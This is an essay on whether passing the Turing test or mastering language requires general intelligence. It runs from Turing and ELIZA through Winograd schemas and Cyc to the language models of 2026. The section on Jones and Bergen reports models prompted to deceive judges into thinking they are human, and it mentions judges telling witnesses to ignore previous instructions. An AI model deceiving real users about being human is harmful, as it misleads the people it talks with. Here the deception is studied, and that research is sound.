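In 1950 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game of open conversation. The judge could raise any subject, so one question about the weather would have been enough to expose Deep Blue as a machine. People later treated the game as a test of every mental ability at once.

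### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game for three people. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for example by describing a woman's haircut as his own, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In the version that became standard, a judge talks to one person and one machine, both trying to seem human, and decides which is the person.

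Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a forecast, not the test's pass mark.

Turing has the witnesses type their answers so that their looks and voices are hidden, because he wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. The witness declines to write the sonnet, takes half a minute to give a sum that is off by 100, and finds the checkmate.

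Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and fail the test for that reason. He replied that this objection would not matter if a machine did pass. So the test was supposed to be informative only when a machine passed it.

### Why a pass seemed to require general intelligence

The judge in a Turing test may raise any topic, so the machine must be able to discuss a tax form, a joke, a mathematical proof or a family quarrel. The formal proof that the test is AI-complete also depends on the judge's freedom to choose the topic.

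The argument assumes a judge who uses this freedom well, someone who knows what people can normally do, notices when an answer is slightly off and follows it up. It also assumes that no trick will get a machine through such questioning. A program can change the subject or plead ignorance once or twice, but a good judge will return to the question, and a stock of prepared answers will run out. If both assumptions hold, a machine can keep answering like a person only if it can do whatever a person can do in writing. Even then, the conclusion covers only what the machine can show in the time allowed.

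### ELIZA

The assumption about judges was in doubt by 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* explains how it worked. ELIZA looked for keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It could also change "you" to "I" and repeat a sentence as a question. It stored remarks containing "my" and returned to one of them when the latest message had no keyword.

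Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to his program, ELIZA, in private. But it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do, and Weizenbaum objected when people saw it as a candidate for Turing's test. ELIZA was a warning that casual judges can be fooled, and Turing's rules don't exclude such judges.

### Objections to the test

Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent, even if the judge were perfect. His imaginary machine, which stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour, would pass any test of that length. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

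Shieber replied that the stored conversations could not fit in the universe. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later paper, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. The requirement claim is about abilities, so neither reply is needed to defend it. If Block's machine could exist, it could hold any conversation a person can hold in an hour, whatever we call the process inside it.

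French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepted that anything that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but thought that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Its philosophers certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats fail this test.

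French's judge first polls people on odd questions, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or how they would rate dry leaves as hiding places. The judge then puts the same questions to both witnesses. People tend to give similar answers because they share a vast number of half-conscious associations, such as the "ugh" in "Flugblogs" or a childhood memory of jumping into leaves. French thought it virtually impossible to program all of these into a computer.

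Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, showed that a simple algorithm could answer such questions using statistics from a very large collection of text. Nobody had to program in the answers one by one, because people write about experiences such as hiding in leaves. More recently, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 short imitation tests on six tasks, including word association, and found that AI systems were getting closer to people.

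French was still right about some kinds of experience. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. But machines passed the Turing test before they became generally intelligent. If French had been right in general, they would have passed only long afterwards, too late for a pass to be a useful signal.

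In 1995 the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that passing the test should not be a goal of AI research. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) summarise Hayes and Ford's reasons in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*. When a machine passes, we can't tell whether the machine was good or the judge was bad. The test also rewards machines for hiding what they can do. In the Loebner competition, a long-running Turing test contest, one winning program mistyped words and then corrected them at human speed. Judges in the same competition also took a person for a machine because the person wrote long, polished, informative paragraphs.

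The philosopher Diane Proudfoot replies that Turing meant to measure the judge's reaction. In 1948 he wrote that whether we see behaviour as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind as on the thing itself. This may be the right reading of Turing, but it further weakens the requirement claim, since many things besides general intelligence can produce that reaction.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

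An experimenter can partly answer Hayes and Ford by including a machine so weak that any attentive judge should catch it. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used ELIZA this way in a public online test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Judges took ELIZA for a person in 22 percent of games and GPT-3.5, a far more capable program, in only 20 percent. The best version of GPT-4 reached about 50 percent, and real people reached 66 percent.

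Jones and Bergen then ran the standard test with two witnesses, which is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a person. In earlier tests of this kind, judges had detected older language models more than 90 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen released the new results in 2025, and the journal version is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

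The 284 participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers for studies. Each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness. The judge chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose the one who seemed human. In the 1,023 games that Jones and Bergen analysed, the median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge had time to ask each witness about four questions.

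Three of the machines were language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. A basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human. A score of 50 percent means the judges could not tell the machine from the human.

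| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges usually caught ELIZA, so they were not just guessing. With the persona prompt, both models passed, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human much more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of what people are like, and a machine can fit that idea better than a particular person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

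The persona's effect is the most awkward result for anyone who treats the test as a measure of general intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both prompts, yet a description of a character doubled its score. Jones and Bergen argue that it still passed fairly, because every program needs instructions and superficial tricks alone can't make a machine seem more human than half the people it is compared with. But they concede that the models could not easily work out for themselves how to seem human, which is a limit on the models' intelligence.

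The judges rarely asked the sort of questions Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few did. Knowledge could even make a witness seem less human, and judges who chose a witness as human because it didn't know something were often right. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models", which is close to Hayes and Ford's complaint.

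### Longer tests and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific and games of exactly 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. With the persona prompt, judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59 percent of games and LLaMa in 56 percent, so both models passed again. ELIZA fell to 17 percent. LLaMa and ELIZA each scored about ten percentage points lower than with Prolific participants in the five-minute games. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, but not enough to tell GPT-5 or LLaMa from a person.

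Segersven and Henttonen ran a Turing test in Finnish in May 2026 and predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail. Finnish is less common in training data than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They also had the model write its own persona prompt. Of the 36 judges, 17 ended up right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges did especially badly when they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Of 23 such judgements, 2 were right and 15 wrong. With so few judges, the true success rate among those who decided could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, and the test didn't include ELIZA as a check on the judges' attention. Still, the model did much better than Segersven and Henttonen expected.

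*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules for a tougher test, which will settle a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a computer to pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who does not. Three judges will each question the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity that depends on who wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, *Bet 1*).

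The bet is still open, and Jones and Bergen's short games don't settle it. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil's side an 85 percent chance. On a separate question (Metaculus, 2022), they estimated that an AI would pass a "long, informed, adversarial" test in May 2029.

### What a pass shows

LLaMa-3.1-405B could chat for 15 minutes as convincingly as most people, but it could not have done most people's jobs. The requirement claim is therefore false for the Turing test as researchers usually run it.

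One reason is that a short, casual conversation samples few of the questions a judge could ask. Suppose a machine would give itself away on one in ten of those questions, and the judge picks among them at random. The machine has a 66 percent chance of going undetected for four questions, about as many as a judge asked in five minutes, and a 31 percent chance for the eleven or so that fit into 15 minutes. At the same pace, the judge could ask 88 questions in two hours, and the machine's chance would fall to about 1 in 10,000.

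This calculation depends on the number and variety of the questions, and extra time doesn't guarantee more of either. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions. A two-hour conversation would also reveal little if every question were about the weekend.

The test was also incomplete from the start, in two ways that better sampling would not fix. A conversation of an hour or two can't include work that takes a week, or show whether the machine will remember on Friday what somebody taught it on Monday. And a machine that has to pass for an ordinary person never needs to do anything an ordinary person can't.

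A version of the test that could still provide evidence about the requirement claim would keep the open questioning and change most of the rest. Jones and Bergen suggest sessions of several hours, expert judges, rewards for being right and practice with feedback. The judges should also be able to set tasks. For example, they could invent a card game, teach it to both witnesses and return two days later to play it, or hand over a household budget that contains a mistake. If the human witnesses were good at such tasks, the machine would gain nothing by feigning ignorance. A machine that passed and still couldn't do most other intellectual work would be strong evidence against the claim.

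If judges could set any task of any length, passing would mean doing everything people do, and the requirement claim would be true by definition. Whoever sets the test has to fix its terms in advance and accept that they leave something out. Kurzweil and Kapor did this in 2002, long before any machine came close, so neither can fairly accuse the other of changing the terms later.

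## Why understanding language was thought to need general intelligence

The Turing test was supposed to be hard because the judge may ask about anything. Researchers working on language had a different reason to think that understanding it requires general intelligence. Even a story for small children contains sentences that make sense only to a reader who knows how the world works. If so, a machine that handles ordinary text as well as people do has already shown that it knows a great deal about the world, without a judge having to devise clever questions.

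### The box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reviewed the field of machine translation in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). In 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on it. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full time, and many of them expected a working system soon. But Bar-Hillel thought that fully automatic translation as good as an experienced human translator's was out of reach, "not only in the near future but altogether".

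Bar-Hillel's main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into French has to decide which, because French has a different word for each. Every reader chooses the playpen without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make the same choice.

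Readers choose correctly because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Neither the story nor a dictionary gives this information. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who also use their own knowledge. A program that relies on neighbouring words might translate "pen" correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it would then wrongly choose the writing tool in "The inkstand was in the pen" too, because the neighbouring words are the same.

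Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that somebody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows endlessly many related facts, such as that it contains more than five chairs and fewer than nine. People work out these facts when they need them instead of storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences when it needed them.

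The argument that language is AI-complete extends this reasoning from one sentence to all sentences. Writers leave out whatever they expect their readers to know. Because they write about every subject, the missing fact may concern the size of toys, a politician's motives or how long glue takes to dry. No limited stock of facts will cover every case. The reader also has to notice which fact matters and often has to derive it. A machine that could do this for any text would have most of what people know and much of their ability to reason, and it is hard to see why it could use them only for reading.

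The argument depends heavily on the words "any text". Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that they occur sometimes, so a human editor would always have to check the output. He also warned against what others had called the "80% fallacy". A program might cut the possible English versions of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, which looks like most of the work. He expected the rest to take many times the effort, and a few percent never to be done.

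Oettinger (1963) called the critique too well known to need repeating and agreed with its main outlines. But Bar-Hillel had also doubted that machines would ever translate well consistently unless their programs enabled them to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". That is hard to reconcile with "imaginable", because it left open the possibility that a machine able to learn would succeed.

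### Winograd schemas

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd published a pair of sentences that isolate the same difficulty. In one, town councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated violence. Changing the verb makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councillors. Hector Levesque, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto, later proposed a test made of such pairs and named them Winograd schemas.

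Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern give a simpler example in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. To work this out, a reader has to know that one thing may not fit inside another because the first is too large or the second is too small.

The pairing prevents a program from doing well by following a simple rule. A program that always picks the first noun, or the nearest one, gives the same answer to both sentences, so it gets exactly one right. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a program scores 50 percent on average. Levesque and colleagues also ruled out pairs that word associations could settle. They rejected a pair in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were either pregnant or carcinogenic,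 since pills can't be pregnant. They wanted the test to be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text would not help much.

They proposed the schemas as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine has to lie about its height and its parents and can escape hard questions with jokes and changes of subject. Two judges may also disagree about the same transcript. A schema has only two possible answers, so the machine can't evade the question and marking doesn't require an expert. A test of fifty questions would rule out success by guessing and take a person about 25 minutes.

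The strongest form of their claim was that anything that answers such questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense we reserve for people. They settled for the weaker claim that it is behaving in a way we would say shows thinking in people. They also predicted that a successful program would need common sense about space, time, emotions and much else. They expected that the most likely route was to write this knowledge down in a formal language, but if statistics worked better, "so be it".

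Some colleagues doubted the Winograd Schema Challenge from the start. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, quote an email that Douglas Hofstadter sent in February 2011. He expected the test to attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve it without solving the problem of understanding. He called Winograd's sentence a great example, but wrote that it was one type among thousands and that treating it as the central problem was misleading. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, guessed that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve the test.

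### Cyc and the missing knowledge

By then researchers on the Cyc project had been trying to write down common sense for more than 25 years. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 at a research company in Austin, Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had all failed to scale up for the same reason, the lack of a large base of knowledge about the real world.

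Cyc's developers assumed that the work would get easier as it went on. People understand new things by comparing them with what they already know, so a program with more knowledge could learn more. For example, if Cyc contained rules about warfare and the fact that medicine resembles warfare in some ways, it could suggest a medical version of a military rule, and a person would only have to correct the details. Once staff had entered about a million facts by hand, Cyc would have enough to start learning by reading.

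*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of those facts. One is that you have to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat used both Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen and Winograd's about the demonstrators to explain why Cyc was necessary. He wrote that statistics could not resolve such sentences, but that the task went "from impossible to trivial" for a reader who knew a few things about boxes and pens. He thought such facts were too obvious to be printed, even in children's books.

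Writing these facts down was harder than it looks, because a fact can be true in some situations and false in others. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery, and you can see neither in the dark. Lenat's team had to attach each fact to the situations in which it holds, and ended up with hundreds of these contexts. By 1995 they had put in 100 person-years of work and entered about a million facts. Lenat said he and Mary Shepherd had started "knowing we had little chance of success", but he now had very high hopes for the next ten years.

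The takeoff never came. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post, quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu which says that Cyc eventually held about 30 million facts and rules and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. That is roughly $7 per entry. In *Cyc*, Liu finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence and adds that the company's secrecy made matters worse.

Cyc did have customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) reports that the Cleveland Clinic worked with a company using Cyc to find patients for clinical studies and give a chain of reasoning for each choice. Stanford Magazine's *He taught AI the facts of life* lists the CIA and Goldman Sachs among others that asked for Cyc's help. It also reports that late in life Lenat argued for combining an engine like Cyc with large language models.

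Lenat bet that what programs lacked was common knowledge, and that people could enter it by hand until the program could learn the rest alone. Cyc passed the million facts he had asked for, and then thirty times as many, without reaching that point. This is strong evidence against his method, but much weaker evidence against his claim that programs lacked common knowledge, because there might be a better way to supply it.

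### Bostrom's version

*Superintelligence* has the clearest statement of what mastering language would imply, which Bostrom presents as a view people often held in 2014. On this view, anyone who creates an AI that understands natural language as well as a human adult has "in all likelihood" either already created an AI that can do everything else human intelligence can do, or is "but a very short step" from doing so.

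To meet the condition, a machine must understand language as well as an adult does, presumably on every subject an adult can read about. Translating contracts or resolving pronouns is not enough. Because of the words "in all likelihood", the rest is a claim about probability, so a single exception would be evidence against it but would not refute it.

The requirement claim predicts that the builders will already have everything else by the time their machine understands language. The phrase "very short step" expresses the unlocking claim.

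However, "short" has no unit, which makes the claim hard to refute. A step could take only a few years but be enormously expensive, or it could need only one new idea that takes twenty years to find.

Bostrom himself gives a reason for caution on the same page. Chess turned out to need only a surprisingly simple algorithm, and he found it tempting to speculate that the same might be true of general reasoning. Understanding language could also turn out to need only a simple algorithm.

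### How translation and the schemas fell

Machine translation improved when systems began learning from large collections of translated text instead of using grammars that linguists had coded by hand for each language. The programmers of these later systems did not have to speak the languages. In 2016 Google began replacing its statistical translation system with a neural network. In the company's tests on simple sentences, human raters found about 60 percent fewer errors in the neural network's translations.

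The new systems became useful well before they could handle the cases Bar-Hillel had worried about. Kocijan and colleagues describe an English sentence in which a gardener used the shovel more than the rake because "it" was poorly made. The German words for shovel and rake have different genders, so a translator has to work out that "it" probably means the rake before choosing a pronoun. In a 2021 test on such sentences, translation systems did badly and chose the masculine form too often. But most sentences don't depend on a choice like this, and readers can put up with an occasional wrong pronoun.

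Bar-Hillel's practical forecast that the best translation would need a human editor therefore held up for more than half a century. His stronger claim about imaginable programs did not hold up. Language models now interpret "pen" in his example as a playpen, although the example is so famous that this alone proves little.

The Winograd schemas were solved much faster. The only contest took place in 2016. In the first round, which came before the schemas themselves, six programs tried to work out what 60 pronouns in ordinary text referred to. The best got 58 percent right, and *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the contest's official page, records that the organisers awarded no prizes and held no second round. Most entrants had coded only the knowledge the published examples needed, and their programs did no better than chance on new examples.

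Kocijan and colleagues collected later results on the standard set of 273 sentences:

| Year | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based program that searched for relevant knowledge | 57% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a language model, with no special training | 71% |
| 2019 (May) | BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 73% |
| 2019 (November) | RoBERTa, with extra training on thousands of similar problems | 90% |
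| 2020 | GPT-3, with no special training | 88% |

People scored 92 percent on about half of these sentences. As Hovy had predicted, a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, led the work behind the May 2019 result.

A language model can answer a schema without anyone programming it to resolve pronouns. One common method is to write the sentence twice, once with "the trophy is too big" and once with "the suitcase is too big", and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. A model trained on enough text about things that do and don't fit will usually assign the correct version a higher probability.

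Researchers tried to restore the challenge with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems written by paid contributors. They used a language model to filter out problems that could be solved from word patterns alone. People score 94 percent. RoBERTa scored 79 percent at first, but by 2021 another model had reached 91.

### Tricks or knowledge

Kocijan and colleagues, who include everyone who made the original proposal except Levesque, concluded that the schemas had been a poor substitute for what they wanted to measure. They had assumed that a program that solved the schemas would have common sense and could act intelligently in general. Both assumptions, they wrote, "turned out to be false". They had also assumed that a machine must resolve pronouns the way people do, the same mistake others had made about chess.

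There is good evidence that the scores overstated the machines' ability. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed this to lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and answers that had leaked into the training text. When they corrected for these, the scores dropped significantly. Other researchers had found that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A machine can choose the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees.

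These flaws can't explain the whole result, though. A program that solved all 37 easy sentences and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent, far below 90. In a set of complete pairs, a program that gets 90 percent of the sentences right must get both sentences right in at least 80 percent of the pairs, so it must be responding to the word that changes. The programs also can't simply have memorised the published schemas, because in June 2019 RoBERTa scored 89 percent on a test drawn from previously unreleased schemas, where people scored 96.

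It is more plausible that the models had learned many of the facts needed to understand the sentences. Lenat was probably right that hardly anyone writes down that large things don't fit into small ones. But people constantly write sentences that would make no sense if this were false, and a program can predict those sentences better if it has learned the fact. This suggests that Cyc was based on a sound idea, that understanding language requires common-sense knowledge, but that entering the knowledge by hand was a less sound way to supply it.

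The models' knowledge was patchy. Kocijan and colleagues point out that even when programs chose the right answer, they often could not pick the right explanation for it. A model trained on pronoun problems may also be able to use a fact about containers only in those problems, whereas a person who knows that fact can also use it to pack a van. GPT-3, which needed no special training on the schemas, still failed on an example from a 1972 thesis about understanding children's stories.

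Some researchers hold that no amount of this knowledge would count as understanding. Sugawara and Tsugita discuss Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict what one islander will say to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus will be exposed when the other islander asks for help with an angry bear, because it has never connected words to anything outside the messages. Sugawara and Tsugita reply that people might also fail such a test, and that a model's training text, if there is enough of it, may well describe using a stick against a bear. They think a test can only provide evidence that a system understands well enough for a stated purpose, and that people with different purposes can reasonably set different standards.

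AI-completeness depends more on the range of a machine's abilities than on what we call them. In 2020, GPT-3 came close to human scores on the Winograd schemas but was nowhere near able to do most human intellectual work, so the schemas did not require general intelligence, whether GPT-3 used tricks or knowledge to solve them. If it used knowledge, Bar-Hillel was right that readers need facts from outside the text, and the error was in a later step of the argument, which assumed that a machine with enough of those facts to read well would also have the rest of human ability.

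The claim that one capability unlocks the rest held up better. In 2017 researchers at Google published a new neural network design, the transformer, and tested it mainly on translation. BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-3 and most later language models are also transformers. Unlike minimax, the search method used in chess programs, the transformer carried over from one supposedly AI-complete problem to many others with little change to its basic design, though with far more text and computing power.

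## What language models gained and what fluent language left out

The transformer became a general tool once researchers trained it to guess how a text continues, a task even simpler than translation. In 2020 the best model trained this way could write fluent paragraphs. By the end of 2026 its successors had settled famous problems in mathematics and could complete about two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects. Those years are the best test so far of Bostrom's claim that it is a "very short step" from understanding language to everything else.

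### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program checks which token came next and adjusts the model to give that token a slightly higher probability. For a large model, the program does this for trillions of tokens. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

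Researchers measure the model's mistakes as loss. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. At 1/4 the loss is 2 bits, and at 1/1,024 it is 10 bits. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, and this average is also called log-perplexity.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) describes what a model learns as its loss falls. A program that knows nothing about English has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. People guessing the next character have a loss of about 0.7. Gwern argues that the remaining gap contains everything the model still gets wrong, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or what each of a dozen scheming dinner guests wants, and that ideal prediction would require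 "nothing less than true understanding".

The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, summed up this view as "Language modeling is AGI-complete". The training text includes a round table of leading economists somewhere, and a model that can't work out what each would argue next will predict that passage less accurately. This is the requirement claim applied to prediction, and it resembles Yampolskiy's proof for the Turing test because a text can contain any question, just as a judge can ask any question.

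Perfect prediction would take more than human ability. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. The page's author only had to multiply, but a model given only the product has to factor it, which is far harder. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper would require knowing how the experiment came out. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, likewise said in a 2023 interview that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it (quoted in The New Atlantis, *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*).

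All of this concerns an ideal predictor, which nobody has. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, readers pointed out that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular system will reach. Gwern had felt the same doubt and thought the argument was too much like a magic trick. Models might have needed more text than exists to learn to reason, or they might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to. nost accepted that perfect prediction would take most human abilities, but saw that a forecast also needs the premise that the reductions in loss people can afford will bring the abilities they want. Those abilities might all depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure.

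### How a low average can hide a failure

One of Gwern's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" incurs one extra bit of loss. That is about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, which barely changes the average, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun.

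The effect is larger when one token decides whether a long text is worth anything. Suppose a mathematical solution has 1,000 tokens and the last one is the answer. With made-up figures, three models might compare like this:

| Model | Average loss on the first 999 tokens | Probability given to the right answer | Average loss on the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 1.009 bits |
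| B | 1.00 bits | 1 in 2 | 1.000 bits |
| C | 0.98 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 0.989 bits |

Model B can solve the problem half the time and model A almost never can, yet their average losses differ by less than 1 percent. Model C has the lowest loss of the three but solves the problem as rarely as A. Predicting commas and stock phrases slightly better lowers C's total loss over the text by 20 bits, while B's ability to find the answer lowers its total by only 9.

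Training on prediction does reward B's ability, but only slightly, and a model can make easier gains elsewhere first. After those gains, only the hard tokens are left to improve on. Gwern concluded that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that small reductions in loss late in training should bring the most intelligence.

OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' summary *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. The score fell by less than a quarter between GPT-3.5, which struggled with school algebra, and the model doing research.

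nost had expected much less. The 2021 post predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That forecast failed badly, though nost had stopped fully endorsing the post within months. But the failure doesn't prove that lower loss was enough by itself, because developers also gave the later models a great deal of training that had nothing to do with predicting text.

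### How long the other abilities took

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The table counts from that date and lists what developers added to get each later ability.

| Ability | Date | Years after GPT-3 | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions in conversation (ChatGPT) | November 2022 | 2.5 | Training on people's ratings of answers |
| Working through hard problems step by step (OpenAI's o1) | September 2024 | 4.3 | Reinforcement learning, and more computing per answer |
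| Software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with success half the time (Claude Opus 4.5) | November 2025 | 5.5 | Tools, and practice in using them |
| Solving famous open problems in mathematics | September 2026 | 6.3 | Better prediction, thousands of agents at once, computer-checked proofs |
| Completing two-fifths of a set of freelance projects (Claude Fable 5.2) | November 2026 | 6.5 | Agents that work for days and check their own results |

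In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets a score, so this training teaches little for the resources it uses.

The five-hour figure in the table is a time horizon, the length of the tasks an agent can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human. The figure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) explains METR's method. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on a later update, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year. Anthropic now describes Claude Fable 5.2 as able to work on loosely defined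 engineering problems for days while coordinating more than a thousand other agents.

By autumn 2026, these gains had extended to research mathematics. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

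In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any algorithm for the NP-complete problem 3-SAT must take exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* credits the core of its algorithm to an internal Claude model that had no human input. The new algorithms are still too slow to settle whether NP-complete problems can be solved quickly.

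Whether research mathematics was a short step from understanding language depends partly on the starting date. Counting from GPT-3 gives six years, but GPT-3 could not reliably understand a children's story, though it wrote fluently, so it did not meet Bostrom's condition of understanding language as well as an adult. If GPT-4 met that condition in March 2023, which is a generous assumption, research mathematics followed three and a half years later. Both intervals are short compared with the decades after Deep Blue.

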